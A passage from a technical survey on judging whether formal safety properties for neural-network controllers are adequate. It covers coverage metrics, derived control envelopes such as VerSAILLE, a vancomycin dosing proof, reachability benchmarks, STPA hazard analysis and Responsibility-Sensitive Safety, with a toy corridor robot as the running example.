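| Program memory | 2 | none | none |

The paper's text reports three gaps in total, although its table marks four modules as incomplete. Some cases had been forgotten in the properties for the arithmetic logic unit and the control unit. No property specified the arithmetic logic unit's carry bit after a logical operation, and the control unit's properties did not properly specify how the input and output interface behaves during a reset.

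The gap in the program counter's properties was deliberate. The program counter holds the address of the current instruction, from 0 to 2047, and normally adds one at each step. The properties did not cover what happens after 2047. In the counterexample, the real circuit returned to 0, but a counter that stayed at 2047 would also have satisfied the properties. The processor's written specification left this case open and programmers were expected to avoid it, so the engineers excluded state 2047 from the check. They made similar exclusions for the stack pointer and parts of the control unit, including one for inactive parts of the data path.

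After these changes, the researchers reported 100% coverage, meaning that the properties determined every output that an engineer had not excluded. Finding three forgotten cases in a small processor that had already passed verification is a good result for an automatic method, but the exclusions rest on human judgement. For example, a program that runs past the last address will start again from the beginning, and whether that is harmless depends on what the program controls.

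### Turning gaps into a percentage

The switch shows one open situation at a time, but a project manager may want to know how much work remains. Counting open situations is infeasible in most circuits. For example, a unit that adds or multiplies two 32-bit numbers, depending on one control bit, has 2⁶⁵ input combinations.

Haedicke, Große and Drechsler (2012), in *A Guiding Coverage Metric for Formal Verification*, group the situations into behaviour classes. Their algorithm takes a counterexample from the switch method and traces which parts of the circuit produced the output, following only the selected branch wherever the circuit has several. Counterexamples that use the same path belong to the same class. The algorithm compares the counterexamples in each class and drops the data values that differ, leaving the control values that select the path. The unit that adds or multiplies has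 two classes, and the algorithm needs at most six counterexamples to find both.

The coverage of an output is then

coverage = 1 − (classes left open by the properties) / (classes left open when there are no properties)

This formula alone can still give a misleading 100%. In the main example, a 16-bit memory can replace the top bit of the stored data with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the other bits is odd or even. There are four classes: no write, a plain write, a write with odd parity and a write with even parity. Three properties appear to cover all four, and the switch method finds no gap. But the property for parity writes requires the top bit to equal an internal signal named "parity", and no property restricts that signal, so the circuit could compute the parity wrongly and still satisfy all three properties.

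Haedicke and colleagues therefore give full credit only to classes whose properties do not rely on internal signals. They multiply the credit for the others by the coverage of the internal signals involved. The memory gets credit only for the two classes without parity, so its score falls from an apparent 100% to 50%. Adding a property that defines odd parity covers half of the internal signal and raises the score to 75%, and adding one for even parity raises it to 100%.

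The same mistake is easy to make with a learned controller. A rule such as "brake when the estimated stopping distance exceeds the gap" guarantees little if nothing constrains the estimate. But the metric does not transfer directly, because it relies on the explicit branches of a circuit design, and it gives every class equal weight, regardless of how dangerous or rare it is.

### Input coverage

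For networks, researchers usually measure how many inputs the properties apply to. Let X be a set of inputs, and let φ₁, …, φₖ be the conditions of the properties. Then

input coverage = |{x ∈ X : φ₁(x) or … or φₖ(x)}| / |X|

The result depends heavily on X. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that choose the quality of streamed video or the rate at which a computer sends data, and generated properties from older, hand-written algorithms that engineers trust. For what the paper calls coverage, X contains the inputs on which the trusted algorithms together rule out at least one output. For support, X contains inputs recorded while a system was running. X could also be the whole input space, measured by volume, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that real data usually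 fill only a small part of that space. A score based on volume may therefore mostly reflect inputs that never occur.

On test recordings from one trusted video algorithm, the generated properties applied to 96% of inputs, compared with 1% for properties that experts had written in earlier work. This comparison is rough because the researchers had to adapt the experts' properties from sequences of steps to single decisions. On recordings from three versions of Pensieve, a neural network that does the same job, the generated properties applied to only 13% to 26% of inputs, and the experts' properties did about as well. The generated properties probably applied less often because Pensieve's choices lead the video player into situations that seldom arise under the trusted algorithm. Measuring input coverage on data from a different policy may therefore overstate how well the properties cover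 the policy being judged.

Properties can also cover most inputs and still be weak. For the networks that control sending rates, Chaudhary and colleagues generated a single property, which applied to at least 96% of the test inputs from each network. It requires the network to change the sending rate but allows it to go either up or down. Similarly, the corridor's rule at p = 7 forbids the robot from accelerating at (7,2) but allows it to hold its speed and crash.

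*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) discards properties that allow too wide a range of outputs, because a property with an unlimited range would apply everywhere and hold for any network. In the experiments, a numerical range could span at most 20% of the possible values. *AutoSpec* generates properties from data and scores them by recall, which is a/(a + b), where a is the number of data points that satisfy a property covering them and b is the number that no property covers. On a task of predicting mobile network speeds, the generated properties reached 99.97% recall, compared with 38.86% for properties written by people. For tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs, the human experts could not write any properties.

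But the generated properties were also wrong more often. Of the data points they covered, 28% had true values outside the allowed range, compared with 10% for the human properties. Even a network that predicted every speed perfectly would violate the generated properties. Learning properties from data can cover the input space quickly, but it summarises typical behaviour, whereas a safety requirement has to specify what must never happen.

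### Why properties around data points cover so little

Most properties that people verify for image classifiers require the network to keep the same answer when each pixel of a known image changes by no more than a small amount. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, observe that such properties "only sparsely cover the input space".

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One test image of a 1 differed from the closest training image by as much as 0.53 in a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a change of only 0.2 to that training image made the network read it as an 8. Any neighbourhood that the verifier can prove safe must therefore stay within 0.2 of the training image, which is too small to include the test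 image. Neighbourhoods of this kind covered 0% of the test images.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a neighbourhood of 0.2 around it spans at most 0.4 of the scale for each pixel. Roughly calculated, the neighbourhood fills at most 0.4⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻³¹², and the neighbourhoods of all 60,000 training images together fill less than 10⁻³⁰⁷. Most of the remaining space looks like static, so this figure matters less than the 0% for real test images. Better verifiers would not help much, because the network does make mistakes close to the training images.

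### Properties that relate one input to another

A global property applies to the whole input space. Since nobody can list the right answer for every input, it usually compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs. A monotonicity property, for example, might require that an output never increases when a certain input increases. Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the output can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

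where K is a chosen constant. To verify such a property, Boetius and Leue join two copies of the network to small extra networks that generate the pairs of inputs and compare the outputs. An existing verifier can then treat the whole assembly as one network with an ordinary property.

These properties are easy to make too strong. For example, if any two similar images must receive the same label, the network must give every image the same label, because a chain of small changes connects any image to any other. Boetius and Leue describe two ways around this. One limits how much the scores may change, and the other lets the network mark inputs where its answer is not robust. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) accounts for the network's confidence in its prediction.

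A sensible global property for the corridor is that, at any given speed, the robot never chooses a faster action when it is closer to the wall. The rival policy violates this property because it brakes at p = 6 but holds its speed at p = 7, so the property detects a fault that A misses. But a policy that accelerates up to p = 6, holds at p = 7 and brakes at p = 8 satisfies both A and the global property, and it crashes in exactly the same way as the rival.

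Global properties have 100% input coverage, but they restrict only how outputs relate to one another. A network that gives the same output for every input is monotone, robust and continuous, so a robot that always accelerates would satisfy all three requirements even if it drove into a wall.

### Properties written in terms of the network's own units

Geng and colleagues propose a different way to cover inputs beyond the training images. Each unit in the networks they study is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. Images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same units on and off, even when their pixels differ greatly. An activation pattern lists the units that are on for nearly all training images of a digit and the units that are off for nearly all of them. The property to verify is that the network gives that digit's label to every input with this pattern.

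The pattern must be strict enough to exclude other digits but loose enough to include most images of its own digit. A pattern that listed only units on which all training images of a 0 agreed matched 967 of the 980 test images of a 0, but also 20 images of other digits. Adding units on which 99% of the training images agreed made the pattern stricter, and it then matched 775 images of a 0 and one of another digit. Patterns that the verifier could prove covered up to 84% of test images, compared with 0% for neighbourhoods.

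*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later enlarged the covered regions by removing units that the proof did not need from a pattern, so that the pattern matches more inputs. It also introduced a way to estimate the volume of the resulting region. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers properties from activations, measures how much of the data the proved regions cover.

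Inputs that match no pattern have no guarantee. A proof about a pattern also shows only that the network is consistent, because the researchers derive the pattern from the network's own behaviour. In one case, a verified pattern for the digit 1 included a test image whose correct label was 7. If a controller made the same dangerous choice in similar situations, this method could produce a verified property that requires that choice.

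Using activation patterns to judge adequacy is also a problem because adequacy concerns every policy that satisfies the property set. A condition on particular units has no meaning for a differently trained network, and retraining can change what the units respond to. Engineers also cannot easily tell which physical situations a pattern covers. Activation patterns are therefore more useful for describing one fixed network than for specifying what any safe replacement must do.

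### Freedom that a safe policy should have

The main objection to completeness checks is that a safety property set is supposed to leave choices open. A carry bit has one correct value, but a robot in an empty room can safely move in several directions. The Turtlebot property about an obstacle ahead allows two of the three moves, and the drone boat property forbids only one, so both fail a completeness check even on the inputs they cover. Where no property applies, every action is allowed. A typical property set for a learned policy will therefore fail almost everywhere, and the few dangerous gaps will be hard to find among the harmless ones.

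To pass the check completely, the engineer would have to choose one action for every input, which amounts to writing the policy by hand. Even that would not establish safety, because a property set that required the rival policy's action in every state of the corridor would pass, and the robot would still crash.

Supporters of completeness checks can reply that engineers should mark the freedom they intend, as Claessen's annotations and the processor's excluded states allow. The check then reports only the gaps they haven't marked. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) goes further and treats anything a specification leaves unstated as a defect, not as permission for the implementer to guess. Under either approach, someone has to state that a choice is free, so colleagues have a statement to examine and dispute, which they wouldn't have if the specification simply omitted the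 choice.

Even when different implementations agree, the property set still needs to be checked for gaps, because the agreement may not come from the specification. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* found that implementers agreed on every decision its specification fixed even when they had not seen the specification. Similarly, if a hundred trained networks all brake near a wall, the properties may still not require braking, and the next network could pass verification without doing so.

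Marking is manageable for a processor with a few dozen outputs, most of which have one right value, but much harder for a policy with many continuous inputs. Dividing each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs into ten ranges gives a billion regions. One method that Jin and colleagues tested divides the input space this way, and on the task with 78 inputs it had not finished after six hours on a 64-core processor. Engineers would have to mark large regions at once, and a large region that looks safe may contain a small unsafe part.

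This can happen even in the corridor. Suppose the engineer decides that the robot is far enough from the wall at p = 6 or below, and marks all three actions as free there. The check now reports only the three states at p = 7. The engineer sees that holding at (7,2) causes a crash and requires the robot to brake at p = 7. The check then passes because every remaining choice is marked as intended. But this is the same repaired property set that allowed the robot to hold its speed at (1,1) and (6,2) and then crash. The check misses this gap because holding at (6,2) is marked as free. To see that the mark is wrong, the engineer has to work out that holding there takes the robot to p = 8 at full speed, where even braking comes too late.

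## The view that properties should be derived from the safety of the whole system

The engineer who marked holding at (6,2) as free had not worked out where that action leads. An engineer can instead work out where actions lead from every state before writing the properties. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe and how the system moves, finds the actions that keep it safe, and requires the network to choose one of them. Supporters of this approach want a proof that the properties are adequate rather than a score from a sample of faulty policies, which can only show that the properties exclude some of the dangerous ones.

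### Working backward from the wall

For a system with finitely many states, the derivation has three steps. As in the definition of adequacy, U is the set of unsafe states and T(s, a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state s.

1. Start with every state outside U. Remove any state in which every action might lead out of the remaining set, and repeat until nothing more drops out. The set W that remains contains the states from which a policy can still stay safe forever.
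2. In each state s of W, allow only the actions that are sure to stay in W: Allowed(s) = {a : T(s, a) ⊆ W}.
3. Require the network to choose one of them: s ∈ W ⟹ π(s) ∈ Allowed(s).

This property is adequate if every allowed starting state lies in W, because each permitted action then keeps the system in W, and W contains no unsafe state. The argument applies to every policy that satisfies the property, whatever the network's weights, and it holds for unlimited time.

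In the corridor, only (8,2) is excluded, because the robot reaches 9 from there even if it brakes. It can stop in time from the other 26 states. Each action sets the robot's next speed, so the whole property fits in a small table.

| Next speed | Positions where the robot may choose it |
|---|---|
| 0 | all |
| 1 | p = 7 or below |
| 2 | p = 5 or below |

The trained policy satisfies this rule in all 26 states. The rival policy breaks it at (7,2), and the policy that crashed by holding at both (1,1) and (6,2) breaks it at (6,2).

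The derived rule permits the same number of policies as property set A (83,682,825,624), but no policy the derived rule permits hits the wall. Set A fails because its restrictions are in the wrong places. For example, it forbids accelerating at (7,0), even though accelerating there is harmless because the robot can still stop at p = 8.

The rule can also help to judge an existing list. A solver searches W for a state where the list permits an action that the rule forbids, and if there is none, the list is adequate. For set A it finds three such states: (6,1), where the robot may accelerate; (6,2), where it may hold or accelerate; and (7,2), where it may hold. The completeness check reported 24 open states for the same list and could not show which were dangerous. When the solver finds a state, the engineer still has to check that the robot can reach it, since a list that banned speed 2 everywhere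 could safely leave (6,2) open.

### Control envelopes and VerSAILLE

A car's position and speed are continuous, so an engineer cannot check its states one by one. Instead, the engineer proposes a formula for the safe region and proves that the permitted actions never lead out of it. A control envelope is a rule specifying which actions are allowed in each state, together with a proof that following it keeps the system safe. Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE, a method that turns such an envelope into an open-loop property for a neural network.

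They write the envelope in differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that alternate between a computer's decisions and physical motion. Differential equations describe the motion, and the logic often makes it possible to prove facts about the motion without solving the equations. A person then proves the envelope safe with KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic.

In the cruise-control example, let d be the gap to the car ahead, c the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest braking available. Full braking uses up a distance of c²/(2B) before the gap stops closing. The safe region is therefore

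d > 0 and d ≥ c²/(2B)

The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may always brake fully, but it may hold its speed only if the gap will still be large enough at the next decision:

d − cT > c²/(2B)

A longer condition of the same kind covers other accelerations. In the case study, T is 0.1 and B is 100. A car closing at 50 covers a distance of 5 before its next decision and then needs another 12.5 to brake, so it may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 17.5. An engineer writing properties by hand probably wouldn't guess that number.

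A method called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about one decision, which relates the current state to the acceleration the controller chooses. The property for the network is

the input lies in the safe region ⟹ the chosen acceleration satisfies the formula

A verifier can check this without any equations of motion, because the earlier proof already accounts for them. The main theorem is that if a sound verifier finds no counterexample, the system stays safe for any number of decisions when the network replaces the envelope. Teuber and colleagues connect the two proofs by constructing a program in the logic that behaves exactly like the network. They call this program the network's nondeterministic mirror. The theorem covers feed-forward networks with most common activation functions, however they are trained. The property is therefore adequate under the model, and an engineer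 who retrains the network needs to repeat only the open-loop check.

Standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they can't handle the squared speed directly. The tool N³V approximates each curve with straight segments, cuts the input space into pieces that don't overlap, and runs an existing verifier on each piece. It then tests every apparent counterexample against the original curve. For one aircraft network, N³V needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a simple expansion of the property could have produced up to 39 trillion.

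### Trained networks that broke the derived rules

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for three tasks. For cruise control, they trained a network with 256 hidden units and found that it chose an unsafe action on about 3% of its inputs. A simulation that started in one of these unsafe regions ended in a crash. They retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds of retraining, it was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup emergency brake could take over. N³V certified the rest of the input space in about two minutes.

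The second network steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, and the researchers expected it to be safe or nearly so. Instead, the verifier found potentially unsafe choices over large parts of the input space. Training used uniformly random gusts, so the sequences of gusts that would push the airship into an obstacle almost never occurred.

Aircraft collision avoidance was the hardest case. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, with a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues reused a control envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for this task. They examined every encounter within the networks' input ranges in which the other aircraft flies level. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

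| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 |

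In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advisory to a descent. Six seconds later the aircraft have an avoidable near mid-air collision. Other researchers had found collisions in such networks by searching backward from the point of collision. For the two networks with safe results, a partial search still found counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Like the earlier proof of the envelope, the analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict".

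When the network breaks a rule, the proof no longer applies, but the system may not crash because the network may never reach the state in question. However, the simulated crash and near-collisions show that some of the violations are real. N³V lists all the unsafe regions, so engineers can use the result to direct further training or decide where a backup controller should take over.

### A dosing rule for vancomycin

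VerSAILLE starts from an envelope that somebody has already proved. Sirman and colleagues had no such envelope for vancomycin and derived their property directly from a model of the body. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In the model, the concentration from a single dose D after time t is

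C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. The concentration rises, reaches a peak and then falls. The time of the peak doesn't depend on the size of the dose, and its height is proportional to the dose. All the exponentials therefore reduce to one constant g, the peak that a dose of 1 would produce. If c is the current concentration and f(c) is the dose the network chooses, the property is

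c ≤ limit ⟹ c + g · f(c) ≤ limit

The proof goes dose by dose. Doses must be far enough apart that each peaks before the next is given, so the amount of drug left from earlier doses can only decline after that. The new dose adds at most g · f(c), which keeps the total within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this reasoning in the proof assistant Rocq and used the network verifier Marabou to check that a trained network satisfies the property. Both checks start from one specification in a language called Vehicle, which reduces the risk that they concern slightly different properties.

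This division of labour works well because the property the network must satisfy is linear, so ordinary verifiers can check it, and all the difficult mathematics is done in Rocq. But the result shows only that a network can satisfy the property. The researchers trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats an infection.

The example also shows how much the proof depends on its model. In the simulated patients, the volume V varies with age and weight, but the property uses a fixed baseline because adjusting V would make it nonlinear. If a patient's true volume is 10% smaller than the baseline, every peak is about 11% higher than the proof assumes. The model also describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.

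The theorem itself has a smaller gap. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given, so any drug already in the patient's blood affects the first decision and is then left out of the sum. The same argument would probably cover this drug if the sum included it and its level was already falling. Rocq checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so a person has to notice when a definition leaves something out.

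### Verifying the whole run of one policy

Reachability analysis also uses a model of the environment. A tool starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach at the next step under one particular network, then repeats this until the end of a chosen period. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, that network is safe for that period.

Reachability analysis doesn't need a property set and doesn't show whether one is adequate. In the corridor, it traces the trained policy's only run. That run is safe, but this result doesn't reveal that property set A also permits the rival. The engineer also has to repeat the analysis after retraining the network. However, reachability analysis can certify a network that breaks a derived rule only in states the network never reaches, so it rejects fewer safe policies than checking the derived rules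 does.

An annual competition gives a good picture of what these tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the requirements cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. These seven tasks show the range:

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
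|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum into range | 2 | 1 s | three tools proved it |
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | all four tools proved it |
| Keep a cart on a spring within bounds | 4 | 20 s | three tools proved it |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | one tool proved it, for a smaller set of starts |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | two tools proved it |
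| Keep an airplane within bounds | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | no tool settled it for all the starts |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The docking task has only four, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and the task covers the longest period. In the pole-balancing task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so small errors in the computed sets build up over hundreds of decisions. The one tool that succeeded reduced the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

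The networks are also small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, and the sets of starting states are narrow. In the cruise-control task, for example, the following car's initial speed ranges only from 30 to 30.2. Progress has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found that five tools on the same benchmarks settled only one more case than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 results as essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in speed, with one tool cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

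*Closing the Loop* also calls scalability the central obstacle. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, represents the network and the physics over all time steps as a single graph and repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases that a graphics processor can handle in parallel. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools, but its guarantee still covers only a fixed number of steps.

Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with several reachability tools on their own cruise-control network. They gave the other tools only 0.009% of the states that N³V had verified. One tool took about 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and three were inconclusive. N³V verified all the states for unlimited time in about two minutes. The comparison shows how useful a good envelope is, but the two minutes don't include the work of finding the envelope and proving it.

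### What the proof takes for granted

A derived property is adequate only under the model it came from. In the VerSAILLE cruise-control model, the car ahead never changes speed. Every network that satisfies the property is safe behind such a car, but the proof does not cover the case where the car ahead brakes hard.

A small difference in how timing is modeled can reverse a result. In the competition's pendulum task, three tools model the controller as choosing a force every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next decision, and they prove that the pendulum swings into the required range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as adjusting the force continuously, and it finds a run in which the same network misses the range. Both results can be correct because they concern different models.

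Engineers can protect themselves by making the model more pessimistic, but the derived rule can then become too strict to be useful. Suppose the corridor's floor may be wet, and the engineer allows any brake command to fail. The robot could then fail to stop from any state in which it is moving, so W contains only the states at rest, and the derived rule forbids the robot from ever setting off. To get a useful rule, the engineer has to assume some limit on how often the brakes fail and support that limit with evidence from the real floor.

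The guarantee can also be limited to runs in which every variable stays within a fixed range. VerSAILLE allows engineers to set these ranges because a network may behave badly on inputs unlike those in its training. For example, a cruise-control model might cover only gaps of up to 100. If the car falls further back and later catches up, the theorem gives no limit on its speed when it comes back within that range.

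The list of unsafe states also has to be complete, because the derivation covers every way of reaching a listed state but misses hazards that nobody listed. The aircraft model, for example, includes one other aircraft but no ground, so a network could satisfy the derived rule and still advise a descent into a hillside.

Finally, the engineer needs an envelope, and control theory provides one only for some systems. For the others, researchers can train a second network to mark out the envelope. Engineers then have to verify that network too, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". According to Teuber and colleagues, researchers working on continuous motion had so far verified such networks only for linear controllers with a single layer.

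### Policies that act on images or language

The cruise-control property works because the network's inputs are the gap and the closing speed, which also appear in the equations of motion. A network that drives from camera images receives pixels instead. To write the same property for it, an engineer would have to define which images show a gap of less than 17.5, in every kind of weather and with every kind of car. That is no easier than defining which pictures show a dog. A model of the whole system would also have to describe how the next image depends on the car's action.

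Safety properties are even harder to derive for policies that converse with people, because the state of a conversation includes what the other person knows and wants, and no equation predicts how that person will respond. For many harms, such as bad advice or manipulation, people also disagree about which states are unsafe.

One reply is to split the policy into a perception network that estimates the gap and a second network that chooses the action. The engineer then derives the rule by assuming that the estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. In the corridor example, if the position reading may be off by 1, the robot may choose speed 2 only when the reading is 4 or below, since a reading of 5 could mean that it is already at 6.

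The trained policy breaks this tighter rule, and it can crash. At (5,2), a reading of 6 makes it brake, which takes it to (6,1). There, a reading of 5 makes it accelerate to (8,2), where it can no longer stop in time. A policy that brakes at every reading of 5 or more satisfies the tighter rule and is safe. The derivation can therefore easily account for bounded sensor error, as long as the actual error stays within the bound.

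The perception network still needs evidence that its error stays within the bound on every image it will process, and nobody can define that set of images. Proponents answer with compositional reasoning, in which each part of the system has a guarantee that the next part may assume. Engineers can then prove the controller's guarantee and rely on testing for the perception network's. The overall claim is no stronger than the tests, but testers know exactly what to measure.

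Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. A monitor compares each change in the real system with what the model predicts and hands control to a simple backup when the two disagree. This helps only if the disagreement appears early enough. If the corridor robot's brake failure first shows at (7,2), the monitor detects it only when the robot hits the wall. Marzari and colleagues also note that methods for blocking unsafe actions at run time have been demonstrated mainly in small, discrete environments.

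For a language agent, the most promising option is to derive rules for the few actions whose effects people can model. Suppose an agent can spend money only through one payment program, and a rule requires that the amount already spent plus the next payment not exceed a limit. This rule has the same form as the vancomycin property, and the same kind of proof shows that the agent can never overspend, although it could still pay the wrong person.

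## The view that no internal check can establish adequacy

The payment rule lets an agent pay the wrong person because whoever wrote it listed only overspending as unsafe. Sceptics expect a similar omission behind every property set. They argue that an engineer cannot rule it out by checking the properties, however thoroughly, because a check can only compare the properties with something else that people have written down or built. Mutation analysis compares them with the code or the trained policy. A completeness check relies on the engineer's notes about which choices should be free, and a derivation relies on a model of the environment and a list of unsafe states. If people overlooked a danger in all of these, the properties will pass every check without covering that danger.

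Suppose the robot's corridor has a door at p = 4, and people sometimes step out of it. The model contains only the robot's position and speed, and its only unsafe states are those with p ≥ 9. The derived rule allows the robot to pass the door at full speed, and the trained policy does so. The rule is still adequate under the model, because every mutant that satisfies it stays clear of the wall. Nothing in the model gives an engineer who reviews the open choices near p = 4 a reason to restrict them. Anyone who had walked down the corridor would see that the robot could hit a person stepping out of the door.

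### Intent that nobody wrote down

The definition of adequacy takes the model and the unsafe states as given, so an engineer can sometimes prove that a property set meets it. The sceptics doubt that the model and the unsafe states match what people want. A proof relates one formal statement to another, and what people want is not a formal statement. An engineer who writes it down has produced another specification, which may also have omissions.

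Goldweber and colleagues, who made the specification-testing tool IronSpec, accept this view. They write that proving a specification correct is "ultimately impossible" because the specification expresses what a developer intended, and that any attempt to match it to that intent will be best-effort.

The objection is strongest when everything in the comparison comes from one source, as when Maji gave two language models the same list of trial conditions.

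### Tasks that people give to networks

Engineers often use neural networks for tasks whose requirements they cannot write out. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues judge that it is "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception, such as one that finds pedestrians in camera images.

They are more hopeful about the system around the network. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, whose requirement fits on one line:

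at all times, the car is moving ⟹ the distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ

Here Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula can be written without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but it is a requirement for the car, not for the perception network. Some of the same researchers had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from system requirements, and Seshia and colleagues describe the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification. Someone also has to decide what counts as an obstacle, because a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag satisfies the formula but may cause a crash behind it.

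A trained policy is also a poor reference for judging properties. Programmers build some of their intentions into code, including ones they forgot to specify, which is why mutating verified code can reveal missing properties. A policy, however, learns only from its reward and training situations. A team that forgot the door when writing the properties probably left it out of the simulator too, so the policy never learned to slow down there. The policy then satisfies the properties, but this is no evidence that passing the door at full speed is safe.

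### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers try to find such omissions by starting from the harm they want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses that matter and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, and the commands it can give. They then consider how each command could be unsafe and what might cause that.

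*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four ways a command can be unsafe and turns each into a requirement that the controller "shall" or "shall not" do something. For the corridor robot's brake command, the unsafe cases might be as follows.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The robot keeps moving when someone steps out of the door |
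| The controller gives it | The robot stops in front of the door and blocks the way out |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot first brakes at p = 8, at full speed |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops for a person and never sets off again |

Only the third case concerns the wall. The others come from thinking about what braking does in a real building, and the model of position and speed contains none of them. All of these cases can occur without a component breaking. In a later version of the slides, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in flight because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed.

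Each requirement traces back to a hazard and a loss, so a reader can look for hazards that have no requirement. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to a learned policy that flies a delivery drone through a forest. They list three hazards: flying too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Their two system-level constraints both concern the distance to obstacles. Because the paper gives both lists, a reader can easily see that the other two hazards have no constraint. They look for causes of failure by adding wind, sensor noise and delays in simulation, and they state that the method gives no formal guarantee.

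### Standards, reviewers and road miles

The car industry's long-standing standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faulty hardware or software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car can fully meet this standard and still crash because it makes bad decisions. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, summarise a draft that divides driving situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Engineers must try to shrink the known unsafe group and discover as many new unsafe situations as they can with a given amount of effort. Some hazards may still be unknown when they stop searching.

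Independent reviewers can help because they haven't spent years working with the designers' assumptions. In slides on robotaxis, Koopman (2024) complains that no independent technical oversight of robotaxi safety is required, and recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance and track them.

Evidence from use can reveal dangers that nobody thought of, but it accumulates slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A car with that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length proves little. To support a claim that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after changing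 the planning software.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that people choose test images instead of drawing them at random from everything a camera might see, and that adding more images does not correct this. They allow for exceptions, such as testing on every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year if the images there change little from year to year, though the result applies only to that hospital.

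### The dispute over Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules for automated driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They begin by conceding that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car with vehicles on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash. It formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care as five rules:

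- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not take the right of way if others haven't given it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

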